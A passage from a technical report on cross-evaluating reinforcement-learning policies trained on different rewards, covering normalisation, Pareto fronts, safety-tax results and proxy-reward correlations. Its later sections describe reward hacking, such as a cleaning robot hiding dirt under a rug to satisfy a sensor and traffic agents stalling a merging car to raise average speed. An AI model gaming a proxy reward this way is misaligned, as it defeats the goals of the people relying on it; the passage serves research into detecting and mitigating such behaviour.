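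Discounting doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ solves this by counting the potential as zero in whichever state an episode ends, including when a time limit stops the episode. In the robot example, the returns would then go back to 5 and 4.

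This solution requires the evaluator to use the same discount as the shaping bonus. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, agents had up to 324 steps to cross the grid, with γ at 0.99. One potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. An agent that only turns on the spot at the start earns a shaping bonus of 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01 per step, which adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps without discounting. The table shows the results of their formulas for this agent and for one that reaches the goal in 20 steps, which also earns a task reward of about 0.94.

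| Behaviour | Discounted total | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 20 steps | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Turns on the spot for 324 steps | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The agent that reaches the goal scores higher than the agent that goes nowhere when rewards are discounted, but lower when they are not. The simplest fix is to leave the shaping bonus out of the evaluation reward, because the bonus is meant to help training.

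Rewards that look harmless can have the same problem. If an evaluator sums the change-in-queue reward without discounting, the intermediate queues cancel, and the total is the starting queue minus the final one. A controller that kept drivers waiting for most of the episode and then cleared the junction just before the end would get the top score.

Habitats also trains with discounting but scores without it, which can change a ranking even when the reward contains no shaping. Suppose one card policy earns 30 points on the first step and nothing afterward, while another earns 1 point on each of 100 steps. The first policy is better under the training discount of 0.95, by 30 to 19.9, but the second wins the undiscounted evaluation by 100 to 30. The best policy for a training reward can therefore score lower on that reward than a policy trained on a different one. Bolouri and colleagues would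 then remove the reward that the losing policy was trained on from the population.

Episode length matters in Habitats too. Evaluation episodes for its simulated robots can last up to 1,000 steps but may end earlier for physical reasons, so a reward that adds a positive constant at every step would favour policies that keep the episode going.

### Three ways to normalise a column

*Normalising* a column means giving its scores a new zero point and a new unit. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) gives the general formula, which in the notation of this report is

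normalised score = (score − base) / (reference − base)

Multiplying the reward by 100 multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the result is unchanged. An amount added equally to every return also cancels. But a constant added at every step raises the returns of longer episodes more, so if policies differ in episode length, the added amounts differ too, and no choice of base can remove them.

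| Method | Zero point | One unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Lowest score in the column | Gap between the lowest and highest scores | Values depend on which policies are in the table |
| Share of a reference gap | Score of a random policy | Gap between the random policy and a strong reference policy | Values become huge when that gap is small |
| Standard deviations above random | Mean score of a random policy | Standard deviation of the random policy's returns | Values become huge when those returns barely vary |

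Habitats uses min-max normalisation for its matrix, which would turn scores of 10, 8 and 0 into 1, 0.8 and 0. Removing the weakest policy would make 8 the lowest score, so its normalised value would drop from 0.8 to 0 even though the policy that scored 8 has not changed.

In the captioning results, removing one model greatly changes the min-max scores of two others. On BLEU-4, the models trained on BLEU, CIDEr, ROUGE-L and METEOR scored 33.2, 31.9, 31.6 and 25.3, which min-max scaling converts to 1, 0.84, 0.80 and 0. Without the METEOR-trained model, the other three get 1, 0.19 and 0.

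The behavioural diversity measure also depends on these values. In the full matrix, the average distance between those three models was only 0.10, which suggested that they behaved alike. After removing the METEOR-trained model and the METEOR column, the average distance is 0.77. The three models and their captions are the same, but min-max has stretched small differences to fill the whole scale.

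A min-max score also doesn't show whether the best policy is any good. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a set of Atari games for testing learning agents, gives the example of Venture. The top agent received a normalised score of 1, but none of the agents came close to human performance.

Fixed references avoid both problems. Atari researchers commonly set the random policy's score to 0 and a human player's to 1. In Breakout, *Atari-5* (2022) lists a random score of 1.72 and a human score of 30.5, so an agent that scores 16.1 gets 0.5, whichever other agents are in the table. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the same reference scores, taking them from earlier work by Mnih and colleagues instead of measuring them again. This is convenient, but new scores are comparable with the reference scores only if the new episodes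 follow the same rules.

This normalization works poorly when the gap between the random and reference scores is small. In Double Dunk, the random policy scores −18.55 and the human −16.4, a gap of 2.15, so an agent that scores 0 gets a normalized score of 8.6. In Private Eye, the gap is about 69,500 points, so an agent that beats the random policy by 2,000 points gets only 0.03. If the reference policy scores below the random one, the gap is negative and better agents get lower normalized scores.

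A newly invented reward has no human score to use as a reference. One substitute is the score of the specialist, the policy trained on that reward. Each other policy's gain over random play is then divided by the specialist's gain. But if the specialist is under-trained, every other policy looks better on that reward than it should.

Bolouri and colleagues use the third method to decide whether an agent has learned anything from its reward. They run a random policy many times and require the trained policy to score more than half a standard deviation above the random policy's mean. The method needs no strong reference policy, but its unit has little to do with how good a policy could be. If random play almost never earns the reward, its standard deviation is close to zero, and one lucky success can produce a huge score. When the standard deviation is exactly zero, the formula in Habitats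 divides by 0.00000001, so one point above the random mean becomes a score of 100 million.

Scores measured in standard deviations also grow with episode length. If rewards on different steps are independent, making an episode four times as long quadruples a policy's lead over random play but only doubles the standard deviation. The normalised score therefore doubles, even though the policy is no better at each step.

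### Averaging across columns

Averaging each row of normalised scores gives an overall winner, but the average is still a weighted sum of the raw scores, with weights set by the normalisation. If there are m columns and one unit in column j equals u_j raw points, each extra raw point on reward j raises the average by 1/(m × u_j), so a raw point counts for more in a column with a smaller unit. In the Atari example, one point in Double Dunk raises the average as much as about 32,000 points in Private Eye.

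With min-max, these weights change with the list of policies. The two delivery robots differ by 7 points on speed and 8 on care, so each gets a 1 and a 0, and they tie with an average of 0.5. Adding a broken robot that nobody would use, which scores 3 on speed and −30 on care, widens the range of care scores to 40 points and raises the lobby robot's scaled care score from 0 to 0.8. The lobby robot's average rises to 0.9, while the corridor robot's stays at 0.5.

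Weighting every column equally can also give some goals more weight than others. If a matrix has one column for care and four for slightly different versions of speed, speed gets 80 percent of the weight in the average. This can easily happen when a program generates the rewards.

A weighted average never ranks some good compromises first, whatever the weights. Suppose a third delivery robot scores 6 on speed and 5 on care. Neither of the original robots beats it on both rewards, and a user who needs at least 5 on each would choose it. Yet for any pair of weights, either the lobby robot or the corridor robot has a higher weighted average. Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning*. The best available combinations of scores form a boundary, called the *Pareto front*, and maximising a weighted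 average never selects a point where this boundary bends inwards. They also recommend plotting the boundary on linear axes, because a logarithmic axis can make it look as if it bends inwards when it does not.

Readers can apply other weights only if the researchers publish the raw matrix, with the unit of each column. To try other normalisations, readers also need the random and reference scores for each column and the spread of the random policy's returns. The researchers should also report the discount, the time limit, the episode lengths for each policy, and the number of unfinished episodes, since some metrics leave those episodes out.

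When researchers name an overall winner, they can also state the weights for which it wins. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on care, the lobby robot scores 10w + 2(1 − w) and the corridor robot scores 3w + 10(1 − w). The two scores are equal when w is 8/15, or about 0.53. The lobby robot is the better choice if w is higher than that, and the corridor robot is better if w is lower.

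## Does gaining on one reward and losing on another show a trade-off?

The lobby robot scores 7 points higher than the corridor robot on speed and 8 points lower on care. These scores don't show that each extra point of care requires giving up almost a point of speed, because they cover only two routes. Suppose the building also has a third route, through the loading dock.

| Route | Speed | Care |
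|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 10 | 2 |
| Loading dock | 9 | 8 |
| Service corridor | 3 | 10 |

A robot trained only for speed still takes the lobby, and a robot trained only for care still takes the corridor. Each has learned its own reward perfectly, so neither uses the dock. The cross-evaluation matrix is therefore the same with or without this third route, but the dock greatly changes how much speed is lost for each point of care gained. Moving from the lobby to the dock gains 6 points of care and loses 1 point of speed. Moving from the dock to the corridor gains only 2 more points of care and loses another 6 points of speed.

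### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no achievable policy dominates it, and the scores of all such policies make up the Pareto front. The lobby, dock and corridor robots are all on the front, since none dominates another. The compromise robot from the previous section, which scores 6 on speed and 5 on care, is not on the front because the dock robot beats it on both.

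Speed and care conflict in this building, because no route scores 10 on both. The two specialists are enough to show this, as long as 10 is the highest possible speed score and every policy that reaches it scores only 2 on care. But they don't show how severe the conflict is. A robot that tosses a coin before each delivery to choose between the lobby and the corridor gets the average of the two specialists' scores. The front therefore can't fall below the straight line between those scores, and it can't go above 10 on either reward. At a speed of 9, the best care score could be anywhere from 3.1 to 10.

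A low cross-score also has three possible explanations other than a conflict between the rewards. Several policies may tie for the top training score, the trained policy may score far below the top, or the evaluation reward may not measure what its name suggests.

| Explanation | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | No achievable policy does best on both rewards | Train for both rewards together, or calculate the front |
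| Indifference | The training reward barely separates policies that differ on the other reward | Look for a policy with about the same training score and a much higher cross-score |
| Failed training | The policy is poor even on its own reward | Compare its diagonal entry with the rest of the column and with a reference policy |
| Flawed metric | The evaluation reward leaves out or miscounts something important | Check which cases it counts, and recompute it from the raw episodes |

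### When the training reward is nearly indifferent

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a small world in which the correct explanation is known. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or cover the patch with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, up to 24. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin.

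Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran each for 40 steps in 20 random layouts. The exploiter covers dirt and never delivers any, while the honest policy takes dirt to the bin.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest | 23.9 | 3.6 |

A clean-looking floor and a clean floor are not conflicting goals, though a researcher who saw only the exploiter's scores might think they were. The honest policy gives up 0.1 of a proxy point and gains 3.6 of the 4 available true points. This loss probably comes from the time limit, because a robot with time for four trips to the bin would get the maximum on both rewards.

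Osei also proved that, over an episode, the rise in the proxy equals the number of loads delivered, plus the number of patches covered, plus one if the robot still holds a load at the end. Delivering a load and covering a patch therefore raise the proxy by the same amount.

When two behaviours earn such similar rewards, small features of training can decide which one the robot learns. Covering dirt takes one action, while a delivery takes a sequence of actions that a robot exploring at random seldom completes. Training also discounted later rewards, which slightly favours the rug because the robot can go straight to the next patch without visiting the bin. Osei trained a network on the proxy, with a shaping bonus to guide it towards dirt and the bin. It ended with a proxy score of 23 and a true score of 0.

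Osei then trained another network with a penalty for covering dirt or ending the episode with an undelivered load. It scored 23 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. This network also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Osei reports only one final policy for each method, on one layout. Even so, the result shows that the true score could rise without any loss on the proxy. The first network may even have done worse on both rewards. Osei's totals show its proxy score rising by two points and the second network's by three, so they can't both have started from the same floor and finished on 23.

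### A waiting-time reward that left drivers waiting

Failed training and a flawed metric can occur together and look like a trade-off. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, trained agents to control a simulated four-arm junction. Every five seconds, the agent chose a green light for either the north–south road or the east–west road. Episodes lasted 1,000 seconds. The researchers kept the network and learning settings the same and changed only the reward:

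- minus the waiting time
- minus the queue length
- the fall in waiting time since the previous decision
- the average speed of the vehicles, which they call a momentum reward because a version for mixed traffic also weights each vehicle by its mass

They trained three agents on each reward and compared them with two rule-based controllers, Longest Queue First and Max Pressure. Longest Queue First is the same kind of rule as in the Manchester comparison, and Max Pressure also uses queue lengths to choose. The table gives the averages.

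| Trained on | Waiting (s) | Queue (vehicles) | Vehicles served | Travel time (s) | CO₂ (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Queue length | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| Fall in waiting time | 4.4 | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 | 16.2 |
| Average speed | 16.7 | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 | 14.3 |
| *Max Pressure (untrained)* | 323.6 | 58.1 | 348 | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| *Longest Queue First (untrained)* | 314.1 | 64.4 | 323 | 35.7 | 24.5 |

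The agents trained on waiting time had the shortest travel time but did worse than the other trained agents on every other measure, including waiting time itself. Their average wait was 320.1 seconds, compared with 4.4 to 16.7 seconds for agents trained on the other rewards. Policies that do far better on the waiting-time reward therefore exist, but training on that reward failed to find them. Mundane and colleagues conclude from these results that optimising a single congestion metric leads to "clear performance trade-offs", but these agents did not optimise waiting time.

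The agents trained on the fall in waiting time make the failure especially clear. As with the two queue rewards in Manchester, a penalty on waiting time and a reward for reducing it have nearly the same goal, though here the reward for reducing it gives extra weight to the wait at the end of the episode. Yet one set of agents averaged 320.1 seconds and the other 4.4. The goals are too similar to explain this gap, but a difference in how well the agents learned can explain it.

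A single unlucky training run doesn't explain the result either. The standard deviation of waiting time across the three agents was only 0.2 seconds, so all three probably learned a similarly poor policy. They may have kept the light green for one road almost all the time. Cars on that road would pass quickly while the other road filled up, which would explain the short trips, the long queue and the low number of vehicles served. Counting how often the lights changed would test this.

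The travel times also have a problem. A trip includes any time the driver spends waiting, so the average trip can't be shorter than the average wait if both averages cover the same vehicles. Here the average trip was 22.6 seconds and the average wait was 320.1 seconds. The travel-time average probably includes only vehicles that finished their trips, though Mundane and colleagues don't say how they treat unfinished ones. Leaving out unfinished trips would also explain why the three controllers that served the fewest vehicles have the three shortest travel times.

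As a rough calculation, suppose 664 vehicles arrived (the number the best agents served) and 381 of them finished in an average of 22.6 seconds. If the other 283 had each spent 300 seconds in the system by the end of the episode, the average over all vehicles would be about 141 seconds. The agent that seemed to have the shortest travel time would then have the longest of any trained agent.

The short trips also disappeared in a second test with cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles. Agents trained on waiting time again served the fewest vehicles, 231, but their average travel time was 62.3 seconds, compared with 49.6 for the momentum reward. Their average wait was 296.2 seconds, longer than their average travel time, so the two averages still can't cover the same vehicles.

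Leaving out the agents that failed removes most of the apparent trade-off in the first test. The momentum reward then has the best average in every column except waiting time, where it averages 16.7 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for agents rewarded for reducing waiting time. This could be a real conflict, but the momentum agents' waiting times had a standard deviation of 11.0 seconds over only three training runs.

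### The exchange rate between two trained policies

Even when training works and the metrics are sound, comparing two policies gives only the average loss on one reward per point gained on the other. In the captioning experiment of Rennie and colleagues, switching the training reward from CIDEr to METEOR gained 0.4 METEOR points and lost 25.8 CIDEr points, or about 64 CIDEr points lost for each METEOR point gained.

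That looks like a very poor trade, although the two kinds of point are not in the same unit. It is a good reason to choose the CIDEr-trained model over the METEOR-trained one, but it is little evidence of how much CIDEr a model has to lose to improve METEOR. Another model may gain 0.3 METEOR points and lose only 2 or 3 CIDEr points, just as the loading dock sits between the lobby and the corridor. Mixed training's failure to beat the CIDEr-trained model overall doesn't rule this out, because a mixture could fail that test and still lose much less CIDEr for each METEOR point gained.

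### Training on weighted mixtures

Researchers can train on a weighted sum of the rewards to find out whether better compromises exist. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on care, the dock robot scores 9w + 8(1 − w). It beats the corridor robot when w is above 0.25 and the lobby robot when w is below about 0.86. One extra training run with equal weights would therefore produce the dock robot, if the learning algorithm worked well.

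Mixtures also solve the problem of indifference. A specialist trains with zero weight on the other reward, so even if it is perfectly optimized, another policy may match it on its own reward and beat it on the other. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that a perfect optimum is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only when all the weights are positive. In the cleaning world, even a small positive weight on deliveries would break the near-tie between the rug and the bin.

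*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) points out that a reward on a much larger scale than the others can dominate a weighted sum even with a small weight. Researchers usually have to try a range of weights.

Training a separate language model for each set of weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues trained one model to follow weights written in its prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". They found that the apparent front depends on the weights used in training. Training mostly on near-equal weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humour and helpfulness. Training more on extreme weights restored it.

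Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar distortion in simulated robots that take weights as an input. A common trick to save data is to relabel each stored experience with the balance of rewards the robot achieved instead of the one requested. A hopping robot that keeps falling over early then practises little beyond the narrow range of balances it reached before falling. The trick made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment, and better in one. Blending the requested balance back into the labels returned 16 of the 19 to normal. A front drawn from trained policies can therefore show a steep conflict that comes from poor learning rather than from the rewards themselves.

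Whether two rewards conflict can depend on the kind of network used as well as on the rewards. Akhter and colleagues revisited an earlier study that used a multi-objective method to train a network on two digit-recognition tasks. They found that the network's design largely removed the conflict between the tasks, so a single solution could be best at both.

### Randomising between policies

Without the loading dock, no weighted sum would select the compromise robot. But a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the lobby and the corridor beats it on both rewards, averaging 6.5 on speed and 6 on care. Changing the odds gives any other point on the line between the lobby and corridor scores. If policies can randomise, the front has no inward bend where policies would be missed by using weighted sums.

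Weighted training still tends to find only the corners of the front, so researchers have to construct the points between them by mixing policies. Whether a mixture is useful depends on what the user needs. The coin toss is good enough if the robot must average at least 5 on care. If it must score at least 5 on every delivery, the coin toss fails about half the time, because the lobby route scores only 2. The compromise robot meets this stricter requirement, assuming it scores 5 each time.

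Mixing two policies is also different from averaging their networks' weights. A mixture chooses one of the policies at random before each episode, which guarantees that its expected score on each reward is an average of theirs. Averaging the weights produces a new policy, which researchers have to score separately.

### Maximising one reward with a floor under the other

Researchers can also ask for the fastest robot whose care score meets some minimum. With a minimum of 5, the fastest single route is the loading dock. With a minimum of 9, the corridor is the only single route that qualifies, but a robot that splits its deliveries equally between the dock and the corridor also meets the minimum, averaging 6 on speed and 9 on care.

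This method can test for a trade-off directly by setting the floor at the highest achievable care score, 10, and checking whether speed can still reach its own maximum of 10. In this building it can't, because the only policy that meets the floor scores 3 on speed. In the cleaning world, a robot with enough time could meet a floor of four deliveries and still get the top proxy score.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used minimum scores, or floors, to fill gaps that weighted training leaves in the front. They first trained several policies with different weights and picked those in the emptiest parts of the front. They then trained each of these further to raise one reward while keeping the others above a floor. The researcher chooses each floor, and the algorithm finds the weight that enforces it by adjusting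 a penalty during training. The method worked with up to nine rewards, and its policies matched or beat a region of score combinations up to 35 percent larger than with earlier methods.

A failed search with reward floors or reward mixtures is still only evidence about one algorithm. If no trained robot scores 9 on speed and 8 on care, a policy with those scores may not exist, or the algorithm may have failed to find it.

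### Calculating the front in small problems

When a problem has a limited number of states and researchers know how each action changes the state, they can calculate the front exactly without training anything. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, do this for agents that run indefinitely and whose score is their average reward per step. They describe a policy by the share of time φ(x, u) that the agent spends in state x taking action u. These shares are never negative, they add up to 1, and for every state x′ they satisfy

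Σ_u φ(x′, u) = Σ_{x,u} φ(x, u) · P(x, u, x′)

Here P(x, u, x′) is the probability that action u in state x leads to state x′. The equation means that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The score on reward j is then

J_j = Σ_{x,u} φ(x, u) · r_j(x, u)

The conditions and the scores are all linear in φ, so *linear programming* can find the highest score on one reward, with or without requiring a minimum score on another. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has over a million policies that always take the same action in the same state, but the linear program has only 40 unknowns.

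The formulas also determine the shape of the front. Luo and Pappas show that the achievable scores form a convex shape with flat sides. Each corner corresponds to a policy that doesn't randomise, and policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. An agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. Li and colleagues found almost the same structure for discounted rewards. Their algorithm solves one single-reward problem to find a first corner, then moves along the front by changing the action in one state at a time. With two rewards, straight lines between neighbouring corners complete the front.

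Osei's cleaning world is small enough for an exact calculation. One layout has at most 25 positions for the robot, two options for whether it is carrying dirt, and three conditions for each of the four dirty cells. That makes at most 4,050 states, or 162,000 with the step count included. Image captioning is far too large for an exact calculation, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word captions. For systems like that, trained policies give only a lower limit on what is possible, and a better training method could raise it.

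### Do specialised methods find better compromises?

Researchers have proposed many methods meant to find better compromises than a weighted sum. These methods adjust the balance between tasks during training, for example by removing the parts of one task's update that work against another. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues at Google tested several of them against well-tuned weighted sums in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022).

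In one experiment, Xin and colleagues trained small networks to translate English into both French and Chinese. For the weighted sums, they trained 54 models, varying the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent and trying six learning rates for each share. The results of the specialised methods all lay on the front that these models had already traced. The researchers concluded that the methods had only reached different points on the same curve.

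They suspect that some of the improvements in earlier papers came from poorly tuned baselines. With only three learning rates per method, the choice of rates changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. A poorly tuned weighted sum falls short of the true Pareto front, so almost any well-tuned alternative appears to reduce the conflict between rewards.

The apparent conflict also depended on the scoring data and the size of the network. When Xin and colleagues paired French with Romanian, which had far fewer examples, the models' errors on the training data formed a clear front. On new sentences the front disappeared, and a weighted sum with a split of about 30 to 70 gave the best results in both languages. In the French and Chinese experiment, larger networks improved on the small network's whole front, so a conflict between two tasks may come from the network's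 limited capacity. All these experiments used supervised learning, and Xin and colleagues left open whether the results hold for reinforcement learning.

### Capability lost in safety training

Language-model developers face the same question when safety training makes a model worse at other tasks, a loss known as the *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training made step-by-step reasoning models less harmful but less accurate on reasoning problems. It called this trade-off seemingly unavoidable with the sequence of training stages it used. A few months later, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reported that safety training did not compromise reasoning when done with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

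Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested one possible cause of the loss. Training changes a network's weights in the direction that most quickly improves the current objective. The best direction for safety may overlap with directions that affect the model's general abilities. Sun and colleagues estimate the general directions from small sets of data on skills such as reasoning and coding, then remove that part of each safety update:

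new update = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the original safety update, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions affecting general ability. For example, if the safety update points north-east and general ability depends on east-west movement, the model moves only north. This protects general ability only approximately because the relevant directions change as the model moves, so the method re-estimates them at regular intervals.

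Using the new updates in a standard two-stage safety training raised the average gain across benchmarks from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion. Sun and colleagues also report separate scores for safety and general ability, which matters because a large gain in safety could hide a loss of general ability in the average. They find a better combination of the two than standard training achieves, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable. They don't claim that interference between updates explains all of that loss, and their results don't show how much conflict remains.

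Other recent results also suggest that the training method affects whether a trade-off appears. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of training models to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. One method reduced a 20-billion-parameter model's accuracy to single digits on three capability benchmarks, while the other preserved much of its ability. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) studied SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA meant to preserve safety during later training. SafeLoRA made two Llama models safer but consistently less capable. In other cases it improved both safety and accuracy, or made both worse. A fixed conflict between safety and capability would not produce all three patterns.

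Training for both goals at once doesn't always find the better compromises. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents for safety, helpfulness or both, in different orders. Changes in the two scores fell close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77), and even joint training did not find better strategies. The study used only one training method, so its results could come from either a real conflict between the goals or a method that keeps missing better compromises.

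## When does agreement between two rewards predict the cross-score?

Every row of a cross-evaluation matrix needs at least one training run, so researchers would like to predict cross-scores without training. One method is to score existing behaviour on both rewards and calculate the *correlation*, which is 1 when the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises. A high correlation is some evidence that a policy trained on one reward will also do well on the other, but it is measured on existing behaviour, while training searches for behaviour that scores unusually well on one reward.

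### How a correlation can mislead

Suppose a company owns ten delivery robots. Nine score the same on speed as on care, with one robot at each score from 1 to 9. The tenth scores 10 on speed and 1 on care. Speed and care have a correlation of 0.54 across the ten robots, but if the company picks the fastest robot, it gets one that is tied for the lowest care score.

The correlation is even higher when the tenth robot's behaviour is rare. It is 0.99 in a log with 100 deliveries by each of the nine ordinary robots and one by the tenth. But a policy trained for speed can still end up repeating the tenth robot's behaviour on every delivery.

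A negative correlation can also mislead. Suppose the first of ten robots scores 1 on speed and 9 on care, the second scores 2 and 8, and so on up to the ninth, which scores 9 and 1. The tenth scores 10 on both. The correlation is −0.45, yet the fastest robot is also the most careful. The correlation summarises the whole log, but the cross-score depends on the top of the speed scale, where there may be very little data.

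### More capable agents and lower true rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out an early systematic study of this problem. They trained agents on proxy rewards, which are measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants, and scored them on the true reward. They used four simulated environments:

- In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few cars among many that follow a model of human driving.
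- In the COVID environment, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules for a population with features of Austin, Texas.
- In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

Pan and colleagues built nine pairs of proxy and true rewards. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a different measure or left one out, and one measured only part of the road. The researchers varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

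| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
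| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine pairs. In four of these it fell abruptly at some network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a *phase transition*.

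In the clearest case, cars join a highway from a side road. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the side road so that nobody on the highway has to brake. The average speed rises because the highway cars far outnumber the stopped one, but the average commute becomes much longer.

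An example with invented numbers shows how average speed and average trip time can rise together. If ten cars merge smoothly and cover 1,000 metres at 20 metres per second, each takes 50 seconds. If one car stops while the other nine drive at 25 metres per second, the average speed rises to 22.5 metres per second. The nine cars take 40 seconds each, but if the stopped car takes 1,000 seconds, the average trip time rises to 136 seconds.

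The glucose result looks less like a malfunction, because whether the proxy failed depends on whose goal counts as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks used so much insulin that their treatment cost more overall. A patient who cares mainly about health would still have preferred it.

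Larger networks didn't always do harm. With the shooting penalty, they flew better, survived longer and earned more game points, even though they fired less. The "No" entries also don't guarantee safety under other kinds of pressure. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, and the agent's true reward rose at first and then fell.

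To test whether the proxies were simply bad, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes from each of two versions of an agent. They saved one version within the first 1 percent of training and the other when the proxy reward was highest. The correlations were mostly positive even where the true reward had fallen, though they were lower for the later version. The only negative correlation was in the merging case, with average speed as the proxy for commute time.

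The correlation was still informative. In the researchers' additional plots, very highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking, while negatively correlated pairs showed the most. But thirty episodes from one policy differ mainly by chance. For example, heavy traffic lowers speeds and lengthens commutes whatever the agent does, which makes speed and short commutes look like the same goal. A correlation within one policy contains little information about how the two rewards will change when training changes the policy.

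Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the harmful policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested performed close to chance on at least one task.

### Staying close to the behaviour where the rewards agree

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising this proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy's.

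The proxy and true rewards were correlated under the base policy in the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments from Pan's study, in a small grid world, and in a language model trained on a reward learned from human feedback. In every case, training on the proxy alone still gave a worse true reward than the base policy did.

The definition also leads to a remedy, which is to penalise the policy for moving away from the base policy. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Training can raise the proxy by raising the true reward or by raising the remainder. How much it can gain from the remainder depends on how far the policy moves, as measured by

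χ² = Σ (new share of visits − base share of visits)² / base share of visits

The sum runs over all combinations of state and action. A standard inequality limits the average change in the remainder to √((1 − r²)·χ²), which gives

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

For example, if r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.8, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. If the policy has moved further from the base policy to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.5 and no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite, so a correlation on existing behaviour can't limit the harm.

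Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with a penalty on this measure in all of these environments and improved the true reward over the base policy. Language-model developers more commonly penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions, which ignores the states those actions lead to. In some of the environments, the researchers struggled to tune such a penalty to prevent hacking while still allowing improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition but trains against every proxy sufficiently correlated with the true reward, rather than a single one.

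The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence. Early in training, higher proxy rewards go with better answers. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, and superficial features can dominate the scores of those answers.

### Why some pair of policies must disagree

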